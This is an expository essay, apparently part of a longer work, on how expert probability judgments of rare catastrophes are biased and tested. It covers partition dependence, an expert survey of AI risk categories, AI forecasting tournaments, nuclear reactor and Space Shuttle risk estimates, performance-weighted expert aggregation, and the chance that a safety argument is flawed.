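Even a careful average can't remove an error that all the experts share, and one such error comes from the list of categories they are given. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to imagine a car that would not start and to divide the possible causes among the branches of a fault tree. The full tree had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Because those causes now belonged under "all other problems", that branch's share should have risen from about 8% to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. Experienced car mechanics also assigned too little to that branch.

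People seem to give far too little probability to a category like Kaplan and Garrick's "other". One explanation is that they forget causes that the tree doesn't name.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that forgetting was only part of the explanation. They suggested that people start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found this bias, called partition dependence, for separate events and for ranges of a continuous quantity. People who knew more about the subject showed less of it, but leading specialists in decision analysis were still susceptible.

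A simple formula describes the idea:

**judged probability = λ/n + (1 − λ) × q**

Here n is the number of categories, q is the probability the person would give without influence from the list, and λ is the weight on equal shares. The list makes no difference when λ is 0, and the person gives every category the same probability, 1/n, when λ is 1.

The wording of a question can have the same effect as a printed list by suggesting possibilities. A person asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two possibilities, yes and no, but may think of seven, one for each day, if asked whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday. Fox and Rottenstreich reported in 2003 that such changes in wording shifted people's answers, but each relevant study had only between 42 and 144 participants.

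Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of those studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They randomly assigned each person to the two-way or many-way wording. The last column below is the weight λ that would account for the difference between the two averages if everyone adopted the possibilities the wording suggested.

| Event | Equal share under each wording | Average answer under each wording | Implied λ |
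|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a scoring title contested by 7 teams | 50% / 14% | 27.7% / 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM's share price rises most among 30 companies | 50% / 3% | 19.8% / 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day falls between Monday and Friday | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% | 0.47 |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 applicants | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% | 0.31 |

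The difference was clear for the two weather questions and the job question. For the scoring title, it was significant in a rank-based test but not in a comparison of averages, and for IBM it was not significant in either. The effects were generally weaker than in the original studies. Ding and Feldman also offered a choice between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM's shares rose most. In the original version of that study, 23% took the bet under the two-way wording and 11% under the many-way wording. In the repeat, 21% and 24% did, with no clear difference between them. The pull towards equal shares therefore seems real, but its strength varies a lot between questions.

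Even a small weight λ can inflate the estimate for a rare event. Suppose the invented panel's members believe that 0.1% of accidents are catastrophic, and the organisers ask them to divide 100% among four severity levels. With λ = 0.3, they would report 7.6%, and the firm would expect a catastrophe about every seven years instead of every 500. With λ as low as 0.01, they would report 0.35%, still three and a half times what they believe.

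Asking about the steps of an event tree reduces this error but does not remove it. Each step has only two outcomes, so answers are pulled towards 50%. With λ = 0.3, a member who believes that a step has a 10% chance of going wrong would say 22%. Multiplying three such answers gives 1.1%, about 11 times the 0.1% implied by the member's beliefs, compared with 76 times for the direct question.

### A panel of 272 AI experts

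*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. The experts used a list of severity levels to rate 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five severity levels for the harm that might occur by September 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no further measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

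The scale covered ten areas of harm. An outcome was catastrophic if, for example, more than a million people died, losses reached $100 billion, or democracy collapsed worldwide. The experts answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, after seeing charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons behind them. In all, 214 people completed the three rounds.

Under business as usual, the average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks the panel rated most severe overall.

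| Risk | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, such as a race between developers | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | between 5% and 10% |

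The estimates for environmental harm (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

For these figures, the experts judged how much harm a whole category of risk, including deliberate misuse and slow social change, would do in five years. The figures are not shares of accidents, unlike the invented panel's 0.1%.

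Saeri and colleagues acknowledge their survey's weaknesses. They describe the figures as summaries of what the experts believe, not calibrated frequencies, and use 10% only as a reference level. Small changes to the severity definitions could move a risk above or below it. The experts know about AI risks but have no established record as forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Having experts rate only their own subject may add to this bias. The experts disagreed most about the catastrophic level. The researchers also warn against combining the 18 figures into a chance that at least one catastrophe occurs, because the catastrophes are probably related.

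The scale also has a gap. In a pilot test with six experts, participants objected that the original $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss was too low. The researchers raised it to $100 billion but left the severe level ending at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They considered adding a sixth level but decided that the gain in precision would not justify the extra effort for the experts.

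### Could five levels have raised the answers?

With five levels, an equal share is 20%. Suppose that an expert believes a catastrophe has a 1% chance and gives equal shares a weight of 0.3, close to the figure implied by the job question. The expert would then report:

**0.3/5 + 0.7 × 1% = 6.7%**

The format alone would have raised the estimate almost sevenfold. Saeri and colleagues did not test whether the number of levels affected the answers, so nobody knows what weight their experts gave to equal shares. That weight could be lower than 0.3, because the experts know the subject far better than the people in Ding and Feldman's study, or higher, because the experts were looking at five boxes and not just at suggestive wording.

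The formula limits how much the format can explain. A pull towards 20% cannot raise an average above 20%, but the average for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. With λ = 0.3, that answer corresponds to a belief of about 22%, so the format would have lowered it slightly. The 12.8% for false information would correspond to a belief of 9.7%, also a small change. Even the low end of the interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9%, would correspond to about 16%.

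The lower figures are easier to explain by partition dependence. With λ = 0.3, no average could fall below 6%, even if every expert thought a catastrophe impossible. The 7% for competitive dynamics with mitigations would correspond to a belief of only 1.4%. Partition dependence is therefore a reasonable explanation for why none of the 24 risks fell below 5%, but not for why the panel put the most worrying ones near 20%.

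There are several rival explanations. The experts may believe what they reported, and with ten areas of harm there were many ways to reach the top level. Some may also have added up losses over the five years. One wrote that it would be hard for pragmatic measures to keep the harm from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. A loss of that size is labelled "economic collapse" on the scale, but ordinary losses can add up to that much without any collapse. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. At that rate, five years of cybercrime would cost about $105 billion, though AI would be involved in only part of it.

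Averaging may have contributed too. The published figures are arithmetic means, and an average of 10% could come from one expert in five giving the catastrophic level 50 points while the rest gave it none. In that case, most of the panel would have thought a catastrophe practically impossible. The narrow intervals don't rule this out, since they reflect only how much the average would vary with a different selection of experts. A bias shared by all the experts would not widen the intervals.

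An experiment could separate the effect of the format from the rest. The organisers would assign experts at random to different numbers of levels, merging or dividing the lower levels while keeping the definition of "catastrophic" the same. With q = 1% and λ = 0.3, experts who saw three levels would report 10.7% on average, and experts who saw ten would report 3.7%. The difference between the two groups gives the weight:

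**λ = (10.7% − 3.7%) ÷ (1/3 − 1/10) = 0.3**

Putting this back into the formula gives the 1%. If both groups gave the same answer, the number of levels would not be the cause. The test would not show whether the experts' beliefs are correct, and it could miss a small effect because the experts disagree widely about catastrophes. But it would be easy to add to the next survey of this kind.

### Forecasts for a higher threshold

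Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) to estimate long-term risks to humanity. Saeri and colleagues report that comparable estimates from such tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, which is 29 to 1,000 times lower than 10%. But the threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 million deaths in the tournaments, compared with one million in the Delphi study.

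A higher threshold should have a lower probability, and the tail exponent α says how much lower. If the Delphi figure is 10% and deaths follow a power law, the exponent that fits the highest tournament forecast is:

**α = ln(10% ÷ 0.35%) ÷ ln(800) ≈ 0.5**

The lowest forecast, 0.01%, gives an exponent of about 1, so the Delphi panel and the tournament forecasters could both be right if the exponent is between 0.5 and 1.

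This rough calculation shows only that the figures can be reconciled. The Delphi panel's 10% applies to each of many separate risks, while a tournament question may cover AI as a whole. The panel's figure also includes outcomes in which money or democracy is lost but few people die. If only a tenth of the 10% involved a million deaths, the exponent would have to be between about 0.16 and 0.69. As with financial losses, a single power law may not hold from a million deaths to 800 million.

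In a newer survey, from May and June 2026, the Institute questioned AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Among other things, it asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming that such an event does happen, both experts and superforecasters saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the medians suggests a probability of roughly 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

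The Delphi panel gave a higher probability of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. A tail exponent cannot explain this difference. The panel may have been more pessimistic, or it may have been thinking mostly of financial and political harm, which did not have to come from a single event.

The Institute also asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's answers.

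| Catastrophe by | If AI progresses slowly | If AI progresses rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The answer for 2030 differs by a factor of about 12 between the scenarios, so an expert asked the question without a scenario would have had to guess which one to assume. Compared with the Delphi panel's 10%, the 2030 answers imply an exponent of about 0.7 for slow progress and 0.3 for rapid progress.

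### Percentages or odds?

How people write down their answers can matter more than anything discussed so far. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports the same median for extinction within 100 years from another survey, of 395 Americans.

The Institute then asked respondents from its sample the question in a different form. It gave them examples of low-probability events, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%.

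In percentages, the most natural small answer is 1%, so someone who thinks an event very unlikely may write 1% or 5% without meaning anything so precise. With odds, "1 in 15 million" is as easy to write as "1 in 100". But odds aren't necessarily more accurate. The Institute introduced odds and examples together, and the examples may have lowered the answers just as the percentage scale raised them. To separate the two effects, it would have to show the examples to people who answer in percentages and ask others for odds without examples.

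The follow-up involved only members of the public. An Institute employee, speaking personally in the discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters. That is plausible, since both groups have more practice with probabilities. But even an effect a thousandth as large as the public's would change their answers by a factor of 750. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists better methods for obtaining low-probability forecasts as one of the Institute's aims for later tournaments.

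The wording of a question can affect experts' answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports surveys in which AI researchers were each asked one of three similar questions about extinction. In 2022 the median answer was 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment caused by future AI advances, and 10% for the same outcome caused by a human inability to control future AI. The second is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and many answers were close to 5% or 10%, so chance may explain part of the difference. Mentioning a specific cause may also have raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine.

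A panel judging a severity split can guard against some of this by asking each member for the catastrophic share twice, first as a percentage and later as the number of accidents per catastrophe. If a member writes "0.1%" and then "1 in 5 million", the two answers differ by a factor of 5,000. The facilitator can show the member both answers and ask which one the evidence supports, and why.

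## How accurate have judged probabilities of rare accidents been?

Even careful elicitation can produce wrong probabilities, and the only direct test is to compare them with what happened. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on 200 days can count how many of those days were wet. But an assessor who gives an accident a 1 in 10,000 chance usually has only one plant or programme to check it against, and may see no accident there during their career.

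A likelihood ratio measures how far a record favours one estimate over another:

**likelihood ratio = probability of the record under estimate A ÷ probability of the record under estimate B**

Suppose an assessor puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, a critic puts it at 1 in 1,000, and the plants then have one accident in 1,000 plant-years. The chance of exactly one accident is about 37% under the critic's estimate and 9% under the assessor's, so this record favours the critic's estimate by a factor of about 4. Someone who was 90% sure of the assessor's figure beforehand, and otherwise believed the critic's, should still be about 69% sure of it. A record of no accidents in those 1,000 plant-years would have favoured the assessor's estimate by a factor of about 2.5. Three accidents in 3,000 plant-years would favour the critic's by a factor of about 67, but engineers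 would probably have changed the plants after the first accident.

### A reactor study and its record

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), a three-year project by 60 people under Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. US plants of the type studied had then run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was about 300 times lower than that limit, and the difference came from its model and the judgements in it. The study gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

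Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Some of the study's choices had raised it, such as giving operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as staff had done during the Browns Ferry fire. Other choices had lowered it, such as a weak treatment of failures with a common cause. The reviewers also doubted the study's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk.

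They were certain, however, that the error bands were too narrow, although they could not say by how much. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted in a footnote that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. It also said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable, according to WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted. A history on the NRC's blog, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), credits the accident with saving the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant dangers. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation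 did not adequately reflect this finding.

The accident supported the study's ranking of causes more than its probability estimates. A model can rank causes correctly even if every probability in it is ten times too low. According to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, the accident became a melt mainly because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, a problem the study had not considered.

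Specialists disagreed even about whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, Inc., concluded that the study's estimates were most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. A 1982 report from the same company found the study's probabilities too low. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, thought the company's 1982 figures were 30 times too high.

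### What counts as a core melt?

The world's reactors have run long enough for a rough comparison, but the result depends on what the assessor counts. Benjamin and colleagues counted three meltdowns (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) in about 15,000 reactor-years up to 2014. The physicist M. V. Ramana, quoted in WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, counted reactors instead, which gives five because three melted at Fukushima. Rose and Sweeting estimated one meltdown per 3,704 reactor-years, using lists compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and an energy researcher because the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents.

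| What is counted | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with the study's 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times |
| Five melted reactors in the same period | 1 in 3,000 | 7 times |
| Core melts, according to Rose and Sweeting | 1 in 3,704 | 5 times |
| Eight accidents that damaged a core, melted or not | 1 in 1,900 | 11 times |
| The first two melts, in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
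| One US accident in roughly 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 4,000 | 5 times |

Some of these counts are better tests than others. One tsunami disabled all three Fukushima reactors, so counting them separately treats one event as three. Core damage is a broader category than the core melt whose probability Rasmussen's team estimated. The count of the first 4,000 reactor-years ends soon after Chernobyl, and stopping a count just after an accident inflates the rate.

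The plants also differed from those in the study, which covered two types of water-cooled reactor in the US. Chernobyl had a Soviet design with a graphite core, and Fukushima stood on a coast exposed to large tsunamis. Rasmussen's team had considered such waves but judged the risk negligible, because designers of coastal plants had to allow for the largest waves expected.

If the assessor counts only US plants, the study's rate predicts 0.2 melts in 4,000 reactor-years, with about an 18% chance of at least one, so one melt is not very surprising. For the whole world, it predicts 0.75 melts, with about a 4% chance of three or more. But even under the rate that fits the worldwide record best, 1 in 5,000, that record is only about 7 times as likely as under the study's rate.

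After Fukushima, critics complained that risk models gave much lower figures than accident statistics did. Siu and colleagues recall that George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, worried that this complaint rested on an oversimplified analysis. Benjamin and colleagues partly defend the Reactor Safety Study. They attribute only one of the three melts, Fukushima, to a risk that analysts already knew about, which makes the rate from known risks 1 in 15,000, close to the study's figure. But people living near a reactor need to know the chance of a melt from any cause, and Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the study's figure for this was too low by a factor of 4 to 10.

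An error of a factor of four would still be respectable for a model built when experience could rule out only rates above 1 in 67. It would also lie just inside the study's own error band, whose upper end was 1 in 4,000, while a factor of seven would lie outside it. Lewis and colleagues' verdict on the error bands is therefore plausible, but the accident record does not prove it. NUREG-1150's later figure for the Surry plant, about 1 in 25,000, is close to the study's estimate but doesn't settle the matter, because it came from much the same method.

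### One in 100 or one in 100,000?

The Space Shuttle's record was much more decisive. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Estimates for the main engines alone varied just as widely:

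| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

NASA had relevant data. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought the failure rate might fall to 1 in 50 for mature rockets and slightly below 1 in 100 for carefully built ones, but probably could not reach 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

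NASA had also largely stopped calculating such probabilities. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, it mainly ranked possible failures by their worst consequence. This ranking helps engineers find dangerous parts, but it would be the same whether a fatal failure had a chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Accounts differ even on NASA's official figure. In the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA director later said it had been 1 in 10,000.

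Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003. That is about one loss in 68 flights, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 5% for the risk per flight. This record is about 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' estimate than under the managers'. The record through Challenger's loss on the 25th flight is already about 800 times more likely. One accident was enough to strongly favor the engineers' estimate because it came early and the two estimates differed by a factor of a thousand. The full record is much weaker evidence that the engineers' estimate was accurate, since a risk of 1 in 30 or 1 in 300 would also be consistent with it.

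NASA later calculated how dangerous the early flights had been. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, took a risk model based on 30 years of flights and applied it to the shuttle as it was at each stage. Benjamin and colleagues reproduce a chart from this work that gives a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew on the first flight. The space history site collectSPACE reported slightly different figures from the NASA analysis, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If these figures are right, the engineers were also too optimistic, by a factor of about ten.

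These estimates are also judgements, made by people who knew how both accidents had happened. If the risk had been 1 in 12 per flight, the chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss would have been about 12%. At the higher rates, it would have been about 7%. NASA could have been that lucky, but the early risk may also have been somewhat lower than the model's estimates.

Hamlin found that the risk barely fell during the first 25 flights, because nobody was fixing its main causes. Engineers had seen hot gas eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, a precursor in the NRC's sense. Officials called this a safety factor of three, because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in tests. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. The redesign after Challenger cut the total risk by about 40%. A later change in how NASA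 applied insulating foam raised it by about 80%, and further changes followed the loss of Columbia. The average of one loss in 68 flights therefore combines periods with very different risks.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked what a careful assessor could have known at the time. When they removed from the model what was learned from the two accidents, the estimated risk for the first flight fell from about 8% to roughly 2%. For the flight on which Challenger was lost, they put the actual risk at about five times what a detailed study would have found. A careful study would therefore have underestimated the risk, but its estimate would still have been about 2,000 times the managers'.

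They found similar gaps for other rockets. The initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family and three times for the American Atlas. There was almost no gap for Delta, whose engineers had already fixed the faults of an earlier rocket. These ratios are useful evidence that assessors underestimate the risks of new technology more than those of familiar technology. But the researchers deliberately chose programmes with a history of accidents or near misses, so their sample would miss a technology that assessors expected to be dangerous but turned out to be safe.

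### Testing the experts first

Experts can seldom be tested on the catastrophe itself, but an organiser can test them on other questions. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this called the classical model. The experts answer the questions of interest and some seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. For the invented firm's panel, seed questions might include how many accidents a group of firms recorded last quarter, or how long staff took to restore data in a recent drill.

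An expert typically gives three values for each question: a low one that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one, and a high one that the answer has a 5% chance of exceeding. If the expert is well calibrated, about 90% of the true answers should fall between the low and high values, with half of those on each side of the middle one. The expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would deviate from this pattern by at least as much as this expert did, purely by chance.

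Suppose the true answers to four of ten questions fall outside an expert's 90% ranges, two above and two below, and the other six are split evenly around the expert's middle values. The calibration score is about 0.10, so the misses could be bad luck. If eight of 20 answers fall outside in the same pattern, the score drops to about 0.006. Because the score depends on the number of questions, experts should all answer the same ones.

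Calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rises as the ranges get narrower. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score falls below a chosen threshold.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight | Estimate of the catastrophic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
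| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 71% | 0.1% |
| B | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 29% | 1% |
| C | 0.0005 | 3 | 0.0015 | none | 10% |

With these invented scores, the weighted average of the catastrophic share is 0.36%, about a tenth of the 3.7% that equal weights would give. Expert C is the most precise of the three but has no influence, because C's precise answers on the seed questions were usually wrong.

Real experts often do as badly as C. In 33 studies since 2006, 227 of 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis, and half scored below 0.005. But 25 of the studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. Organisers would have trouble finding these experts by reputation. In the few studies where experts ranked one another, the rankings correlated negatively with performance, and weighting experts by how often other researchers cited them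 worked about as well as weighting them equally.

Performance weights had the best combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, compared with three for equal weights and four for averaging the experts' quantiles (the values they gave at each percentage). This comparison favours performance weights, because the organisers used the same seed questions to choose the weights and to score the result. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, raised this objection in 2008. When he left out one seed question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and tested them on the omitted question, the advantage of performance weights was much less clear.

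Cooke replied that this test was biased against performance weights. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. Other researchers then tried every way of splitting the seed questions into one set for choosing weights and another for testing them, which gives 1,022 splits for ten questions. Performance weights did better than equal weights overall, although their calibration was worse on new questions than on the ones used to set them. Some caution is still reasonable, because users of the classical model produced nearly all the data and good seed questions take a lot of work to find.

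### Does skill on seed questions carry over?

In one early study, experts' scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict their scores on questions from their own field. Experienced and inexperienced experts did about equally well outside their field, but the experienced ones did much better within it. Skill at judging uncertainty therefore seems to depend on the subject. This is a reason to doubt judged probabilities of AI catastrophes, because no panel has experience of them.

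The seed questions also test experts on larger probabilities than a panel may need to judge. An expert whose 90% ranges contain about 90% of the answers has shown some skill with chances of about 1 in 20, but a panel judging the catastrophic share may need to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. Checking an expert's "1 in 1,000" directly would take thousands of questions, far more than typical studies ask.

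Seed questions would be more useful for the separate steps of an event tree. For example, the panel might give a 10% chance that staff fail to reverse the harm in time. If drills at other firms can provide questions about similar failures, the organisers can test the experts on something very close to what they have to judge. But they could not test whether the experts had noticed a common cause that would defeat all the safeguards at once. Poor scores would still be a good reason to discount an expert, since somebody who is badly overconfident about last quarter's accidents is unlikely to be reliable about far rarer ones.

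### Forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI progress now have a short record. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 169 experts and superforecasters. When the Institute assessed their accuracy in September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and four of those were about what AI systems would be able to do. The Institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

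| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would give a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap hydrogen from renewable electricity and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not doubt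 technology in general. On both of these, the experts' forecasts were further from the outcome than the superforecasters'.

Across all resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than members of the public. But the individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat the assumption that trends would continue.

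The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most accurate forecasters did not agree about catastrophe, so others cannot simply adopt their view. The correlations between accuracy on short-term questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With only 38 questions and small differences in accuracy between participants, the Institute could have missed a weak relationship. But weighting these forecasters by their accuracy so far would probably change the group's estimates of catastrophe very little.

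Skill at judging rare accidents is hard to assess partly because of how forecasts are scored. A common rule squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If no catastrophe happens, the penalty is 0.000001 for a forecast of 1 in 1,000 and practically zero for a forecast of 1 in a million. On an ordinary question about something that did happen, forecasting 60% instead of 70% adds 0.07 to the penalty, about 70,000 times the difference between the two catastrophe forecasts. A forecaster's average score therefore measures almost nothing about their skill with tiny probabilities.

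The underestimate of AI progress is still relevant to the risk. In the Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 0.08% if progress was slow and 1% if it was rapid. Suppose a forecaster who accepts both figures had given rapid progress a 10% chance. Their combined estimate would have been about 0.17%, and learning that progress was rapid should raise it to 1%. That is almost a sixfold increase, but the new estimate is still far below that of somebody who says 10%. The two now disagree about how much harm very capable AI systems would do, and test scores don't measure that. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, that will be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

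## How low can a judged probability credibly go?

The Space Shuttle flew often enough to show that an estimated risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight was far too low, but no record will be long enough to test an estimate of 1 in a billion. An estimate that low depends entirely on the argument behind it, which may contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the chance of such a mistake can be far larger than the probability the argument gives.

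Their reasoning starts from what a safety report can tell its readers. The report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Readers need the probability whether or not the argument is sound, which is:

**P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)**

Here X is the catastrophe. The formula follows from the axioms of probability. Ord and colleagues add two empirical claims: arguments that look conclusive sometimes have serious flaws, and when they do, the catastrophe may be much more likely than the report states.

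Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report's argument is flawed (the argument uncertainty) and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The first half of the formula gives 0.99 in a million and the second gives 10 in a million, so the reader's total is about 11 in a million. If the report's estimate had been zero, the total would still be 10 in a million.

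A mistake could also have made the report's figure too high. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when the stated probability is tiny, almost any other value is higher. The same allowance for error would hardly change a stated probability of 10%.

### How often are arguments flawed?

Ord and colleagues looked for error rates in other fields. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treated this as a lower limit on serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also estimated from hospital studies that staff give the wrong dose 1% to 2% of the time. People who assess risks probably do arithmetic more carefully, so Ord and colleagues suggested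 a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per simple calculation.

The formula uses the share of risk assessments with a flaw serious enough to undermine the conclusion, and none of these rates measures quite that. About 38% of retractions were for misconduct rather than honest error. Another study found errors in 11% of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, but most came from rounding and transcription, and many of these would leave a paper's conclusion intact. A figure between 0.1% and 1% is a reasonable starting point for a carefully checked argument, though it is more a judgment than a measurement.

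Assessors can more easily judge how likely an argument is to be flawed if they divide it into its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because of its theory, which left out the then-unknown heat from radioactive decay. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error: one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If an assessor gives the theory a 99.9% chance of being adequate, the model 99% and the calculations 99.9%, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 1.2%, and most of it comes from the model.

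### Safety reports for particle colliders

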